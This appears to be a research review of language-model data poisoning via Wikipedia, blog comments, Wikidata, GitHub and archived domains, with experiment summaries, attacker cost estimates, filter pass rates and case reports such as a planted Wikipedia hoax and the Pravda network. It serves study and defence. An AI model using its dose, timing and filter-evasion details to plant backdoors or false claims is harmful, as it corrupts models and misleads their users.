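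In a later test, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 105 billion tokens, of which 0.001% (about a million tokens, or some 1,700 articles of average length) was vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. The experiment tested base models completing phrases such as "side effects of" and does not show how much of the effect would remain in a chatbot.

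Alber and colleagues also sorted the sources in The Pile by how easily someone could add misinformation to them if a developer rebuilt the dataset today. They rated Wikipedia "stable" because its editors police it, and gave the same rating to the medical database PubMed and collections of court opinions. They rated the web crawl, GitHub and Stack Exchange "vulnerable". Their estimate that 27.4% of the medical terms in The Pile come from vulnerable sources therefore excludes Wikipedia.

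They qualify this rating, noting that vandalism of less popular articles may escape detection and that a well-timed edit could still get into a dump. PubMed's contents pass some form of review before they appear, whereas most Wikipedia edits appear before anyone checks them. The evidence on hoaxes suggests that "stable" fairly describes an article with many watchers, but not an unwatched one.

### The doses in Wikipedia terms

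OLMo 2's corpus contains 6.17 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, so 250 of them would be about 0.004%. The attack is harder than that small share makes it sound, because Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, while the average document in this source has about 600. An attacker who added one sentence to each of 250 articles would plant far less text than they did.

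A fairer comparison uses tokens. OLMo 2's Wikipedia source has 3.7 billion tokens, and its main pretraining mix has 3.9 trillion. The table gives the share of the Wikipedia text that an attacker would have to replace to match each experiment. That share depends on whether a larger corpus needs the same amount of poison, as Souly and colleagues found for triggers, or the same percentage.

| Experiment | Poison used | Share of Wikipedia text, same amount | Share of Wikipedia text, same percentage |
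|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 tokens | 0.011% | 0.17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish at 0.001% | 1 million | 0.027% | 1.1% |
| Alber and colleagues, vaccines at 0.001% | 1 million | 0.028% | 1.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 100 claims at 0.1% | 100 million | 2.7% | More than 100% |

The last figure means that an attacker could replace every word of Wikipedia and still poison less than 0.1% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call a dose of 0.1% practical. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia, state that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's training data, and conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data. Souly and colleagues repeat the 0.27% figure.

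The 4.3% figure looks like a misreading. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a corpus of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. With that share, the same calculation gives 0.009%, which is about a tenth of the main poisoning rate Zhang and colleagues used but still nine times the 0.001% at which their gibberish attack survived.

Even the 0.009% figure assumes that the attacker replaces the whole text of every article reached, whereas the 6.5% estimate counts articles that would contain some malicious text. Adding a 35-token sentence to a 600-token article changes about 6% of it. At that rate, malicious text would make up roughly 0.0005% of the corpus, and the edits would be less obvious to editors than replaced articles.

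Sampling can reduce the dose further. *SwaFlow* (2026), which describes a set of language models trained on the Olmo 3 mix, reports that a run of 2 trillion tokens uses only 30% of the Wikipedia text. At that rate, about 75 of 250 altered articles would reach the model, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Is repeating one article as good as poisoning several?

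GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, so about 74 altered articles would have produced 250 exposures. It is uncertain whether these would have the same effect as 250 separate documents, because Souly and colleagues generated each document separately and did not test repeats.

In one side experiment, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them were packed into the same batch. The researchers suggest that the model must make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text. Repeated passes over an article fall in different batches, so each would add an adjustment, which is mildly encouraging for an attacker.

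Repeating one document may still plant a trigger less effectively than using different documents. In the gibberish experiments, each document had different random text after the trigger, so the only pattern the model could learn was that gibberish follows the trigger. A model that trains on one altered article several times could instead memorise that article's exact text and fail to produce gibberish when the trigger appears elsewhere. None of the experiments measured whether this happens.

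There is better evidence on how models learn claims. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the training data of partly trained OLMo models. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased each time. After every step, the team measured the probability the model assigned to the words that completed sentences about the invented facts.

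Each exposure raised that probability immediately, and it then fell gradually until the next exposure. Exact repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the test, 2,000 steps after it began, ten passes over one false passage had raised the probability about as much as one pass over each of ten differently worded versions.

But the test ended about 1,100 steps after the last exposure. In a full pretraining run, tens or hundreds of billions of tokens can separate two passes over the same Wikipedia article, so the model has much longer to forget. Chang and colleagues found that forgetting follows a power law, fast at first and then slower. They also found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, while training the model for longer beforehand made no significant difference.

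The experiments on planted claims also relied heavily on repetition. Zhang and colleagues had only 4,000 distinct training conversations for their 100 comparisons. If each was shorter than 100 tokens, it must have appeared at least 250 times to fill 100 million tokens. Alber and colleagues would have needed to use each of their 50,000 articles about ten times to reach the 1% dose. These studies show that repeated text can shift a model, but they repeated it far more often than any published training recipe repeats Wikipedia.

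### How a false sentence competes with correct text

If an edit adds a 35-token sentence and a model trains on it three times, the edit contributes about 100 tokens of training data. The experiment with Mont Blanc and Everest used about 10,000 times as many tokens for each false claim. One edit is therefore very unlikely to change what a model has learned about the height of a famous mountain, which thousands of pages state correctly.

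A false claim about an obscure subject has less correct text to compete with. An article on a minor composer, for example, may be the only page that gives the composer's birthplace. But a model may not retain the birthplace, whether it is true or false. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the gain from a single exposure faded, and they use this to explain why language models are poor at rare facts in general.

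False claims are probably most likely to stick when little contradicts them and they spread beyond the altered article. Mirrors, translations, news stories and developers' own processing, such as the Olmo 3 exercises, can all repeat a false sentence. Chang and colleagues also found that paraphrasing made invented facts less tied to their exact wording. Models trained on paraphrases did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones.

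### Does text from a reliable source count for more?

Some experiments suggest that models learn to give more weight to text with features that previously accompanied useful information. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements that linked made-up names to real people. One tag marked statements that agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and another marked statements that contradicted them. The team then trained the models on new statements with the same tags but no accompanying questions. When tested on the new names, the models relied more on statements with the tag that had earlier marked accurate ones.

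In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li studied how many facts a model can store when seven-eighths of its training text is junk. Junk that resembled random facts sharply reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored, unless training went on much longer. Adding a special marker to the useful text restored part of the loss. They compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

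If the same thing happens in ordinary pretraining, a model would give more weight to a false sentence in Wikipedia than to the same sentence on a new website, because the text around it in Wikipedia is accurate. But other Wikipedia articles that state the fact correctly would get the same extra weight. Both experiments also used explicit markers that separated good text from bad perfectly or almost perfectly, while many corpora contain articles as plain text without a web address. A model might use encyclopedic style as a marker instead, but anyone can imitate that style.

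Neither experiment tested a lone falsehood in an otherwise accurate source, which is the case that matters here. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags applied to whole sources, and neither result suggests that a model would discount only the false sentence.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have taken a real Wikipedia dump, altered as many articles as an attacker could plausibly reach, and trained a model on it at the weight developers normally give Wikipedia. Zhang, Souly, Alber and their colleagues used standalone documents instead of edited articles. Graf and colleagues worked with web comments, and they set the amount of poison in their training runs separately from their estimate of what would pass the filters. The study of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians covered only a small number of honest edits.

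The result of the missing experiment is hard to predict. Short, plausible sentences carry much less poison than the test documents did, but mid-training could raise the dose considerably. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 7.11% of OLMo 2's smallest mid-training mix. If an attacker had replaced the text of 6.5% of the articles, the poison would make up 0.46% of that mix, more than four times the highest dose that Zhang and colleagues tried.

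In fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the training data. It failed when all of it came at the end and the learning rate was falling. This hints at how late exposure might work in mid-training, when the learning rate also falls. But developers mix Wikipedia throughout mid-training, so some of the poison would arrive while the learning rate was still high. Nobody has measured the net effect.

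Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs at several doses and check which ones remain at the end. A developer could run a similar test without vandalising Wikipedia by adding harmless false sentences to a few hundred obscure articles in a private copy of a Wikipedia dump, then asking the finished chatbot about them.

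## Comments, forums and other open pages

Strangers can add text to many websites besides Wikipedia, including blogs, forums, question-and-answer sites and code repositories. Graf and colleagues argue that the comment sections of ordinary websites give an attacker far more opportunity to insert text than Wikipedia does. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, while Wikipedia supplies well under 0.1%.

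### From a comment box to a corpus

The researchers wanted to estimate how many of the pages that Common Crawl visits could carry a planted comment into a finished corpus. Posting on real websites might have harmed people, so they worked with stored copies. They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for traces of comment systems and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers, about 37 words per pair, and ran the pages through the filtering steps published with Dolma 3.

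| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted text survives extraction from the page | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying the rates for all the steps gives 0.13%, although the paper's introduction reports 0.15%.

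Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for a backdoor. Anyone can see whether a page has a comment section, and about 4% of the comments planted on such pages reached the corpus, so getting 250 in would take about 6,300 comments. An attacker who chose pages blindly would have to try about 186,000. Targeting only English pages with comment sections might cut the number of comments to about 2,600. On Wikipedia, the estimate by Carlini and colleagues implies nearly 4,000 edits to get 250 in, before accounting for any filtering.

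Poisoning training data through comments takes about as many attempts as doing it through Wikipedia, but comments are easier to hide. An attacker could spread them over months and thousands of unconnected sites, while Wikipedia edits have to be made within about a day and are all recorded in one public log.

The estimate's main weakness is that it doesn't account for moderation. The researchers replaced comments that websites had already published, so the planted text never had to get past a spam filter or a moderator. They also posted comments automatically on their own test copy of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages they found, but they had set it to allow anonymous comments. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages accepted posts from people without an account. If one planted comment in ten got past moderation, an attacker would have to post 63,000 comments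 instead of 6,300.

The wording of a comment mattered much less. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned ones. The team also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had failed, but this didn't significantly improve their chances of passing. The filters score whole pages, so the text around a comment probably matters more than the comment. One page scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic despite a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

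Advertisements turned out to be useless for poisoning. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in stored pages, because browsers load advertisements separately after the page.

### What rewriting removes

Some corpus builders have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To test how this rewriting affects poison, the team had GPT-4o mini rephrase 257 to 310 poisoned pages for each of four attacks, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

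Random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages, and text repeating an earlier passage word for word in 1.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. In the attack meant to make a model answer dangerous requests, the harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Without its trigger, the backdoor can't work as planned, though the model would still train on the harmful text.

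This favours the same kind of poison that lasts longest on Wikipedia, the fluent false claim.

### Other filters, other results

The 5.5% figure comes from one set of filters, and others give very different results. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, the programs that collect training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, generates plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes, which website owners can serve to crawlers. Its text passed the filters of three open corpora 0.1% (DCLM), 13% (FineWeb) and 50.8% (C4) of the time.

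These filters selected text by its format, sometimes by trivial details, and none of them checked whether it was true. The researchers built pages of computer-generated nonsense, and 91.9% of them passed FineWeb's filters. When the researchers left out the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed.

The researchers also found real cases. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of deliberate junk from three websites. An earlier page had entered the published FineWeb corpus. It came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. The two crawls that the researchers searched contained 36 pages from that maze, so one in 36 got through, close to the 3% they had measured when they ran the maze's archived pages through the same filters themselves. The finding shows that planted text can get from a live page into a released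 corpus. It doesn't show how often a stranger's comment would survive, because these sites belong to the people who made the tools.

Developers may also start filtering less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), individual filters kept between 13% and 45% of the text, yet a 1-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the unfiltered text. A developer who acted on that result would let in many more planted comments.

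### When Common Crawl visits

A comment also has to be on the page when the crawler arrives. The first version of the study by Carlini and colleagues has an appendix on Common Crawl, but it gives no method for predicting when the crawler will reach a particular page. Crawls took place roughly once a month, and the selection of pages changed considerably between them. Of the 3.15 billion pages in the crawl of September and October 2022, 1.3 billion had not been in any earlier crawl.

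The attack in the appendix does not depend on timing. The attacker buys a lapsed domain that was in an earlier crawl, fills it with poisoned text and waits. No editor can revert the text, and links from the old domain can lead the crawler to new domains. Searching ten years of crawl records for suitable domains cost $0.84 in computing fees.

The researchers did not carry out the attack, and their experience with the domains they bought for the image study suggests that waiting for a crawler to visit may not always work. One of those domains received more than 90% of the recorded visits. Domains that failed to return a normal page in consecutive crawls seemed to drop in priority. The researchers had set their domains to return error messages, which may have made the crawler visit them less.

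Filtering can make a small amount of poison much more concentrated. One megabyte of text is a negligible part of Common Crawl. If it got into CC-100, a multilingual corpus built from the crawl, it would make up about 0.001% of the English portion but 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

Deleting a comment after Common Crawl has archived it does not remove it from the archive. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication, so when a publisher asks for a removal, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them in its public indexes. The archive also contains pages from a large network of pro-Kremlin websites, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

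### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes to see whether such text would change them. They chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one side, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

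The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that score. The percentages in the headings are the poison's share of the training text.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
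| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shift in the base models was about 19 points at every model size at the highest dose, but at the lowest dose it was much larger in the bigger models. One likely reason is that the team trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage of poison meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data.

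Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, removed most of the effect in the two largest models. The remaining effect is hard to distinguish from noise. A shift of a point or two means little with 20 test questions per pair, and in the 709-million-parameter model, a tenth of the dose left a slightly larger shift than the full dose.

Planted preferences may not always fade in large models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and still found a measurable effect after post-training that included a further stage. The two teams used different training data and tests, either of which could explain the disagreement. Like the other teams that studied planted claims, Graf and colleagues relied on heavy repetition. Even at the lowest dose, their largest model must have trained on each of its 40 short texts roughly 250 times.

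### Is Wikipedia too small?

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% of Common Crawl pages with Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments can affect more data than the whole encyclopedia. However, the first figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the second is a share of the documents left afterwards. Filtering removes most clean pages as well, so poisoned documents would make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus, or around 2% if other pages passed at about the same rate as those with comments.

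That makes their case stronger in theory, but both figures assume that the attacker comments on every page with a comment section, which would take about 107 million comments in a crawl of 3.15 billion pages. Each comment would also be only a few dozen words on a much longer page, so the share of poisoned text would be far smaller than the share of poisoned documents.

Few attackers need that much. Wikipedia makes up a small share of a modern corpus but still supplies millions of articles, far more than the 250 an attacker might want to alter. Its size limits only attacks that need a fixed percentage of all training text, as the product comparisons might.

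An attacker who wants to spread a false claim about an obscure subject has reasons to prefer Wikipedia beyond its share of the corpus. Most corpora include the Wikipedia article, sometimes with extra weight, whereas a blog comment that gets past moderation has about a 4% chance of being included. Journalists and translators may also repeat what the article says, which they would rarely do with a blog comment. But people look for bad edits on Wikipedia, whereas nobody may be checking the comments on a neglected blog.

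A paired experiment could largely settle how poisoning through blog comments compares with poisoning through Wikipedia. Researchers could add the same false claims to a few hundred Wikipedia articles in one private copy of a corpus and to the comments under a few hundred blog posts in another. They would then run both copies through the same filters, give each source its usual weight, train a model on each copy and ask both models about the claims after post-training. To measure how many comments get past moderation, they would need website owners to accept harmless test comments without warning their moderators.

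Developers could also disclose how they treat comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or filtering them separately. If leading developers already do this, attackers largely can't use comments to poison their models, which makes Wikipedia the better target.

### Wikidata

Wikidata is a database of facts run by the Wikimedia Foundation. Its entry for Bulgaria, for instance, pairs the property "anthem" with the name of a song. Anyone can edit Wikidata, with or without an account, and bots import much of the data from other databases.

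*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, roughly five times as many as the English Wikipedia. Patrollers can't read them all, so they rely on a program that scores each edit for signs of vandalism. On the paper's test data, patrollers using the existing program would have to check 55% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism. A new program based on a language model cut that to 29%, but it still needed testing with editors before Wikidata could adopt it.

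Vandalism there can spread quickly to other products. In 2017, someone changed the listed anthem of Bulgaria to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhone users who asked for the anthem got that answer. The false answer came from retrieval rather than training, as with the picture of Donald Trump.

How often Wikidata publishes copies matters more for training. According to its download page in 2022, Wikidata published full dumps every week. A false statement added at a random moment and left up for two days has about a 29% chance of getting into a weekly dump, compared with 6.7% for a monthly one. But the dump contains database entries instead of prose, so a corpus builder who wants sentences has to generate them.

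Wikidata's facts also appear in some Wikipedia articles, often in the summary box at the side. The source text in a Wikipedia dump contains only an instruction to fetch the fact, so the dump doesn't include a false value. A crawler can still copy the value from the web page.

A single false entry in a database can affect many answers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of someone asking DBpedia, the database extracted from Wikipedia, which politicians were gang members. One altered article could add an innocent person to the list. Some question-answering datasets store database queries instead of fixed answers, so the altered entry would change their answers too.

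### Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, including the well-known Stack Overflow for programmers. Newcomers can post answers straight away, but their edits to other people's posts need approval. Users vote answers up or down and flag bad ones, and moderators can delete them. Corpus builders can easily use the votes to drop answers that nobody found useful, but they can't filter Wikipedia articles this way because the articles have no votes.

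*Stack Overflow* (2017), a study of copied code, describes the data dumps that the company behind the question-and-answer site used to publish every three months under an open licence. The company stopped sending them to the Internet Archive, a digital library, in July 2024. Kandpal and colleagues found that dumps from its new export tool lacked many questions. For the Common Pile, a training dataset, they therefore combined the last official dumps with copies that volunteers had uploaded in December 2024. Developers who use volunteers' copies have to trust the volunteers as well as the site, because an uploader could alter the text before sharing it.

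### Public code repositories

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a stranger can change someone else's project only if its owners accept the change. But anyone with an account can publish a new project without review, or comment on public projects that allow it.

An attacker does not need to time a GitHub comment. Kandpal and colleagues took the comments in their corpus from an archive of GitHub activity that records each comment as first posted and leaves out later edits. If someone posts a false statement and corrects it a minute later, the corpus still gets the false version.

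New projects face little checking of their content. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran code from Poison Fountain through the published filters of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. The filters, which mostly checked whether the code looked like code, passed it 93.6% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary code from GitHub. Three of the researchers examined a sample by hand and found that 66.5% of the code files misused existing functions, called nonexistent ones or contained broken logic.

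The team did not upload any of it, so the test did not cover GitHub's moderation or the selection of projects by licence or popularity. A tool called Slopinator already packages Poison Fountain's code as projects and uploads them automatically. Nobody has yet trained a model on the output to measure its effect.

### Fan wikis

Fan wikis cover subjects such as a video game or a television series. Many use the same software as Wikipedia, so they also keep page histories and let editors revert changes. Each wiki's administrators decide who can edit, and if they lose interest, vandalism can stay on the page indefinitely.

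The Common Pile got its independent wikis from a volunteer archive that may have copied a given wiki only once, years ago, along with any vandalism then on its pages. Because their software saves every revision, researchers could measure how long bad edits last on these wikis in the same way as on Wikipedia, but no one appears to have done so.

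## Case reports of edits aimed at AI systems

People who edit live websites to influence AI systems usually don't know what text went into a model, unlike researchers who poison a private corpus, because most developers keep their training data secret. Several such efforts are on record, and the evidence that they affected a model varies widely.

### An invented world championship

Ron Stoner invented a world championship title for himself in *6 Nimmt!*, a 1994 card game that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release, written by a language model, about his supposed victory in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about the title to the game's Wikipedia article and cited the press release as its source, finishing the whole process in about 20 minutes.

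The paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until 2026, when Stoner described the hoax on his website and someone removed it within minutes. He had asked several leading models who the *6 Nimmt!* world champion was, and he reports that they named him. He says this happened because the models searched the web, found the article and the press release, and treated them as two sources that agreed, although he had written both.

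Stoner picked a question on which this was likely to work. He estimated that only about ten useful pages on the internet address it, and he knew of no real champion whose name could conflict with his. A false claim about the world chess champion would have had to compete with thousands of correct pages.

The test is good evidence that chatbots that search the web can repeat a planted claim. It is weaker evidence that the Wikipedia edit mattered, because a search for the champion might have turned up 6nimmt.com anyway. Stoner doesn't report testing the website and the edit separately. He also doesn't report asking with web search turned off, which would have helped to show whether any model had already learned the claim in training.

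He predicts that if the edit survived long enough, every frontier model trained after the page was copied would absorb it. The edit very probably got into Wikimedia's dumps. Wikimedia published two a month in 2025, so a paragraph that lasted most of that year is in more than a dozen. If it was live by March 2025, it may also be in the Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues built from that month's dumps. The corpus is public, so anyone can check whether it contains the edit.

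The rest of the prediction goes too far, because some developers reuse copies of Wikipedia that are years old. A model that did train on the paragraph might see it only once or twice, and Chang and colleagues found that the gain from a single exposure fades. However, there was almost no competing information about the subject, which would make the claim easier for a model to pick up.

Because Stoner publicized the hoax, it is also hard to test whether later models learn the claim from Wikipedia during training. If a new model with no web access names him as champion next year, it could have learned this from an old Wikipedia dump, the press release, or articles about the hoax. To trace the claim to Wikipedia, a researcher would have had to put it nowhere else and keep quiet about it, which would have meant misleading human readers for even longer.

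How quickly an AI system repeats a falsehood can sometimes show whether it came from training data or retrieval. A picture of the reporter Maxwell Zeff replaced one of Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, in Spiegel's Wikipedia article. *Researchers pursue link between Wikipedia and AI*, a post on Beutler Ink's company blog, reports that within 48 hours AI platforms were returning his picture when Zeff searched for Spiegel. Developers don't collect a new corpus, train a model and release it in two days, so the platforms almost certainly retrieved the picture.

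### Honest edits about animal welfare

Brazilek and colleagues studied what an edit does to a model during training, which Stoner's questions could not show. They used the sourced passages that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians add to articles. According to a summary of their study, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a small campaign can "measurably and selectively" shape how models handle a topic.

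The team started with 125 edits to 115 or 118 articles (they report both numbers). They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what Aldi's policy is, and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores Aldi has. They then applied three methods.

TrackStar, the first, compares gradients, which are the directions in which training on a piece of text would push a model's parameters. It scores a passage as influential for a question if the two push the model in similar directions. The team used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They could match 36 of the edits with a passage on another subject from the same article, which controls for the article's fame and writing quality. If the subject made no difference, each kind of passage would take half of the top places.

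For the questions about animal welfare, the group's passages took 68% of the top five places, 66.6% of the top ten and 63.7% of the top 15. For the other questions, they took about half. This difference is unsurprising, since a passage about hens in cages is more relevant to a question about hens than a passage about a company's history is. TrackStar can score text that a model has never trained on, so the result doesn't show that Llama had learned anything from these edits.

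The second method, MAGIC, estimates how a model's predictions would change if one document were missing from its training data. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on 118 documents from the group's edits and 118 ordinary Wikipedia articles. They did this five times, with the documents in a different random order each time. For animal welfare questions, the ten most influential documents all came from the group's edits in every run. For the other questions, about five of the ten did, as expected by chance.

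This is better evidence than the gradient scores because the model was trained on the documents. But half of its fine-tuning documents came from the campaign and the rest were general articles, so the fine-tuning data contained little other text on the campaign's subject.

Five passages reached the top ten in at least three of the five runs. One covered the promise by Olive Garden's owner to phase out eggs from battery cages, and campaigners' complaints about slow progress. Another covered a New Zealand supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027. The team noticed that these passages contained specific dates, organisations and commitments, while scorecard ratings and brief political positions ranked high less consistently. Five passages are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, it would help hoaxers, because a date is as easy to invent as a vague claim and makes the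 writer look better informed.

For the third method, the team fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the animal welfare passages and another on the ordinary articles, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on animal welfare passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
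| Fine-tuned on ordinary articles | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each copy became more than a quarter better at predicting its own kind of text and slightly worse at predicting the other. But the team apparently tested the copies on the same passages they had trained them on. A model nearly always predicts text better after training on it, so the improvement may be little more than memorisation. The team also acknowledge that they measured predictions, not what a chatbot says in conversation.

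### From small models to commercial ones

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the 125 edits "have already shaped" how frontier models handle animal welfare, but they tested none of those models. They reason that the volume of training data might dilute the effect by a factor of 15 to 30, but that Wikipedia's extra weight, repetition of the same facts elsewhere and the surrounding article text reduce the dilution to a factor of two to five.

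Those figures are hard to reconcile with published recipes. If each of the 118 documents had 600 tokens, the average for OLMo 2's Wikipedia source, together they would make up about 0.000002% of OLMo 2's main pretraining mix. They were half of the documents in the MAGIC test, so they would be diluted more than 20 million times. Share isn't the only factor, as Souly and colleagues found with backdoors, but no experiment supports a reduction of only two to five times. The claim that every known recipe gives Wikipedia extra weight is also wrong, since Olmo 3's main pretraining used only about two-thirds of its Wikipedia text.

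A model is more likely to learn about Olive Garden's promise if newspapers and press releases also report it, but in that case the model might have learned about it without the Wikipedia edit.

Readers of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum saw this problem and proposed better tests. One suggested comparing claims on Wikipedia with claims that aren't, matched for how likely they are to be true and how often they appear elsewhere. Another suggested finding a model whose training text included only about half of the group's edits and asking it about all of them.

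The second idea is attractive because the same people wrote all the passages, but early edits may differ from later ones, for example if the volunteers began with the best-known companies. The group could avoid this problem by listing its planned edits in advance and randomly choosing which to make first. Researchers could then test new models, with web search off, on both halves of the list.

### Where advocacy differs from poisoning

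The definition of data poisoning, read literally, covers anyone who edits Wikipedia with future models in mind, including someone who corrects an error. It describes the mechanism well enough but does little to show which edits are objectionable.

The animal welfare edits are better described as advocacy than as poisoning, because they are factual and meant to comply with Wikipedia's rules. A developer who read them all would have little reason to delete them from a corpus. Stoner's paragraph, by contrast, disappeared minutes after he explained where it came from. A reasonable test for distinguishing advocacy from poisoning is whether the edit could stay on the page once everyone knew who had made it and why.

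One commenter on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI, still objected that Wikipedia is supposed to describe its subjects neutrally and not serve as a propaganda tool. A defender replied that the group uses reliable sources and leaves out personal opinion. Another commenter pointed to Wikipedia's rule against "meatpuppetry", which forbids recruiting people to influence decisions on the site. The reply was that the rule concerns bringing allies into a dispute between editors, and that inviting newcomers to work on a subject is allowed. That reading seems right for adding sourced passages, but it would no longer hold if the volunteers turned up together to defend a passage that other editors wanted to remove.

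One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum expected administrators to react badly to any deliberate agenda. Another accepted the study's reasoning but rejected the practice on moral grounds, because a model's answers on a disputed subject would lean towards the views of whoever last edited the page before a developer copied it.

Even honest edits are open to the objection that they are selective. Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to give each point a fair amount of space within its article. A group can follow that policy in every article it edits and still add only one kind of fact to more than a hundred articles. Someone who looks up Olive Garden reads one paragraph about eggs, but a model trains on all the group's paragraphs and might begin to associate restaurants in general with animal welfare. The study gives some evidence against this, since the group's passages influenced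 other questions about the same companies no more than would be expected by chance.

Editors could better judge such campaigns, whether by animal advocates or egg producers, if each group published a list of its edits. Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose who pays them but has no equivalent rule for volunteers who edit for a cause.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI tools. The network's operators almost certainly intend to influence language models, according to DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington. Earlier investigations had found the network's articles among the web results that chatbots retrieve. In April 2026, DFRLab published the results of a search for the articles in Common Crawl.

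In November 2024, the archive contained 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it contained about 40,000. The site makes collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a directory that crawlers can follow. Since the network owns its pages, nobody else can revert them.

DFRLab also tested what a model had memorised. Its researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. They could not properly test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer, so they tested other state-linked material instead.

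| Material | What Common Crawl had | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Article from January 2023 by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced it almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Did not reproduce the content tested |
| Ordinary pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | No article text in the pages checked | Did not reproduce the content tested |
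| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary, distributed through Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Reproduced it almost word for word |

The Glassbridge pages failed because their text appears only after a browser runs a program on the page, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run such programs.

The RT result is strong evidence that a propaganda article reached a model's training data, but it doesn't establish how the article got there, because other sites may have copied it and Meta has not released its corpus. Completing an article from its first sentence is also much easier for a model than repeating the false claim to someone who asks about Ukrainian laboratories, which is the behavior that matters. The Doppelgänger result shows that a site can have thousands of pages in Common Crawl without leaving any trace that this method detects.

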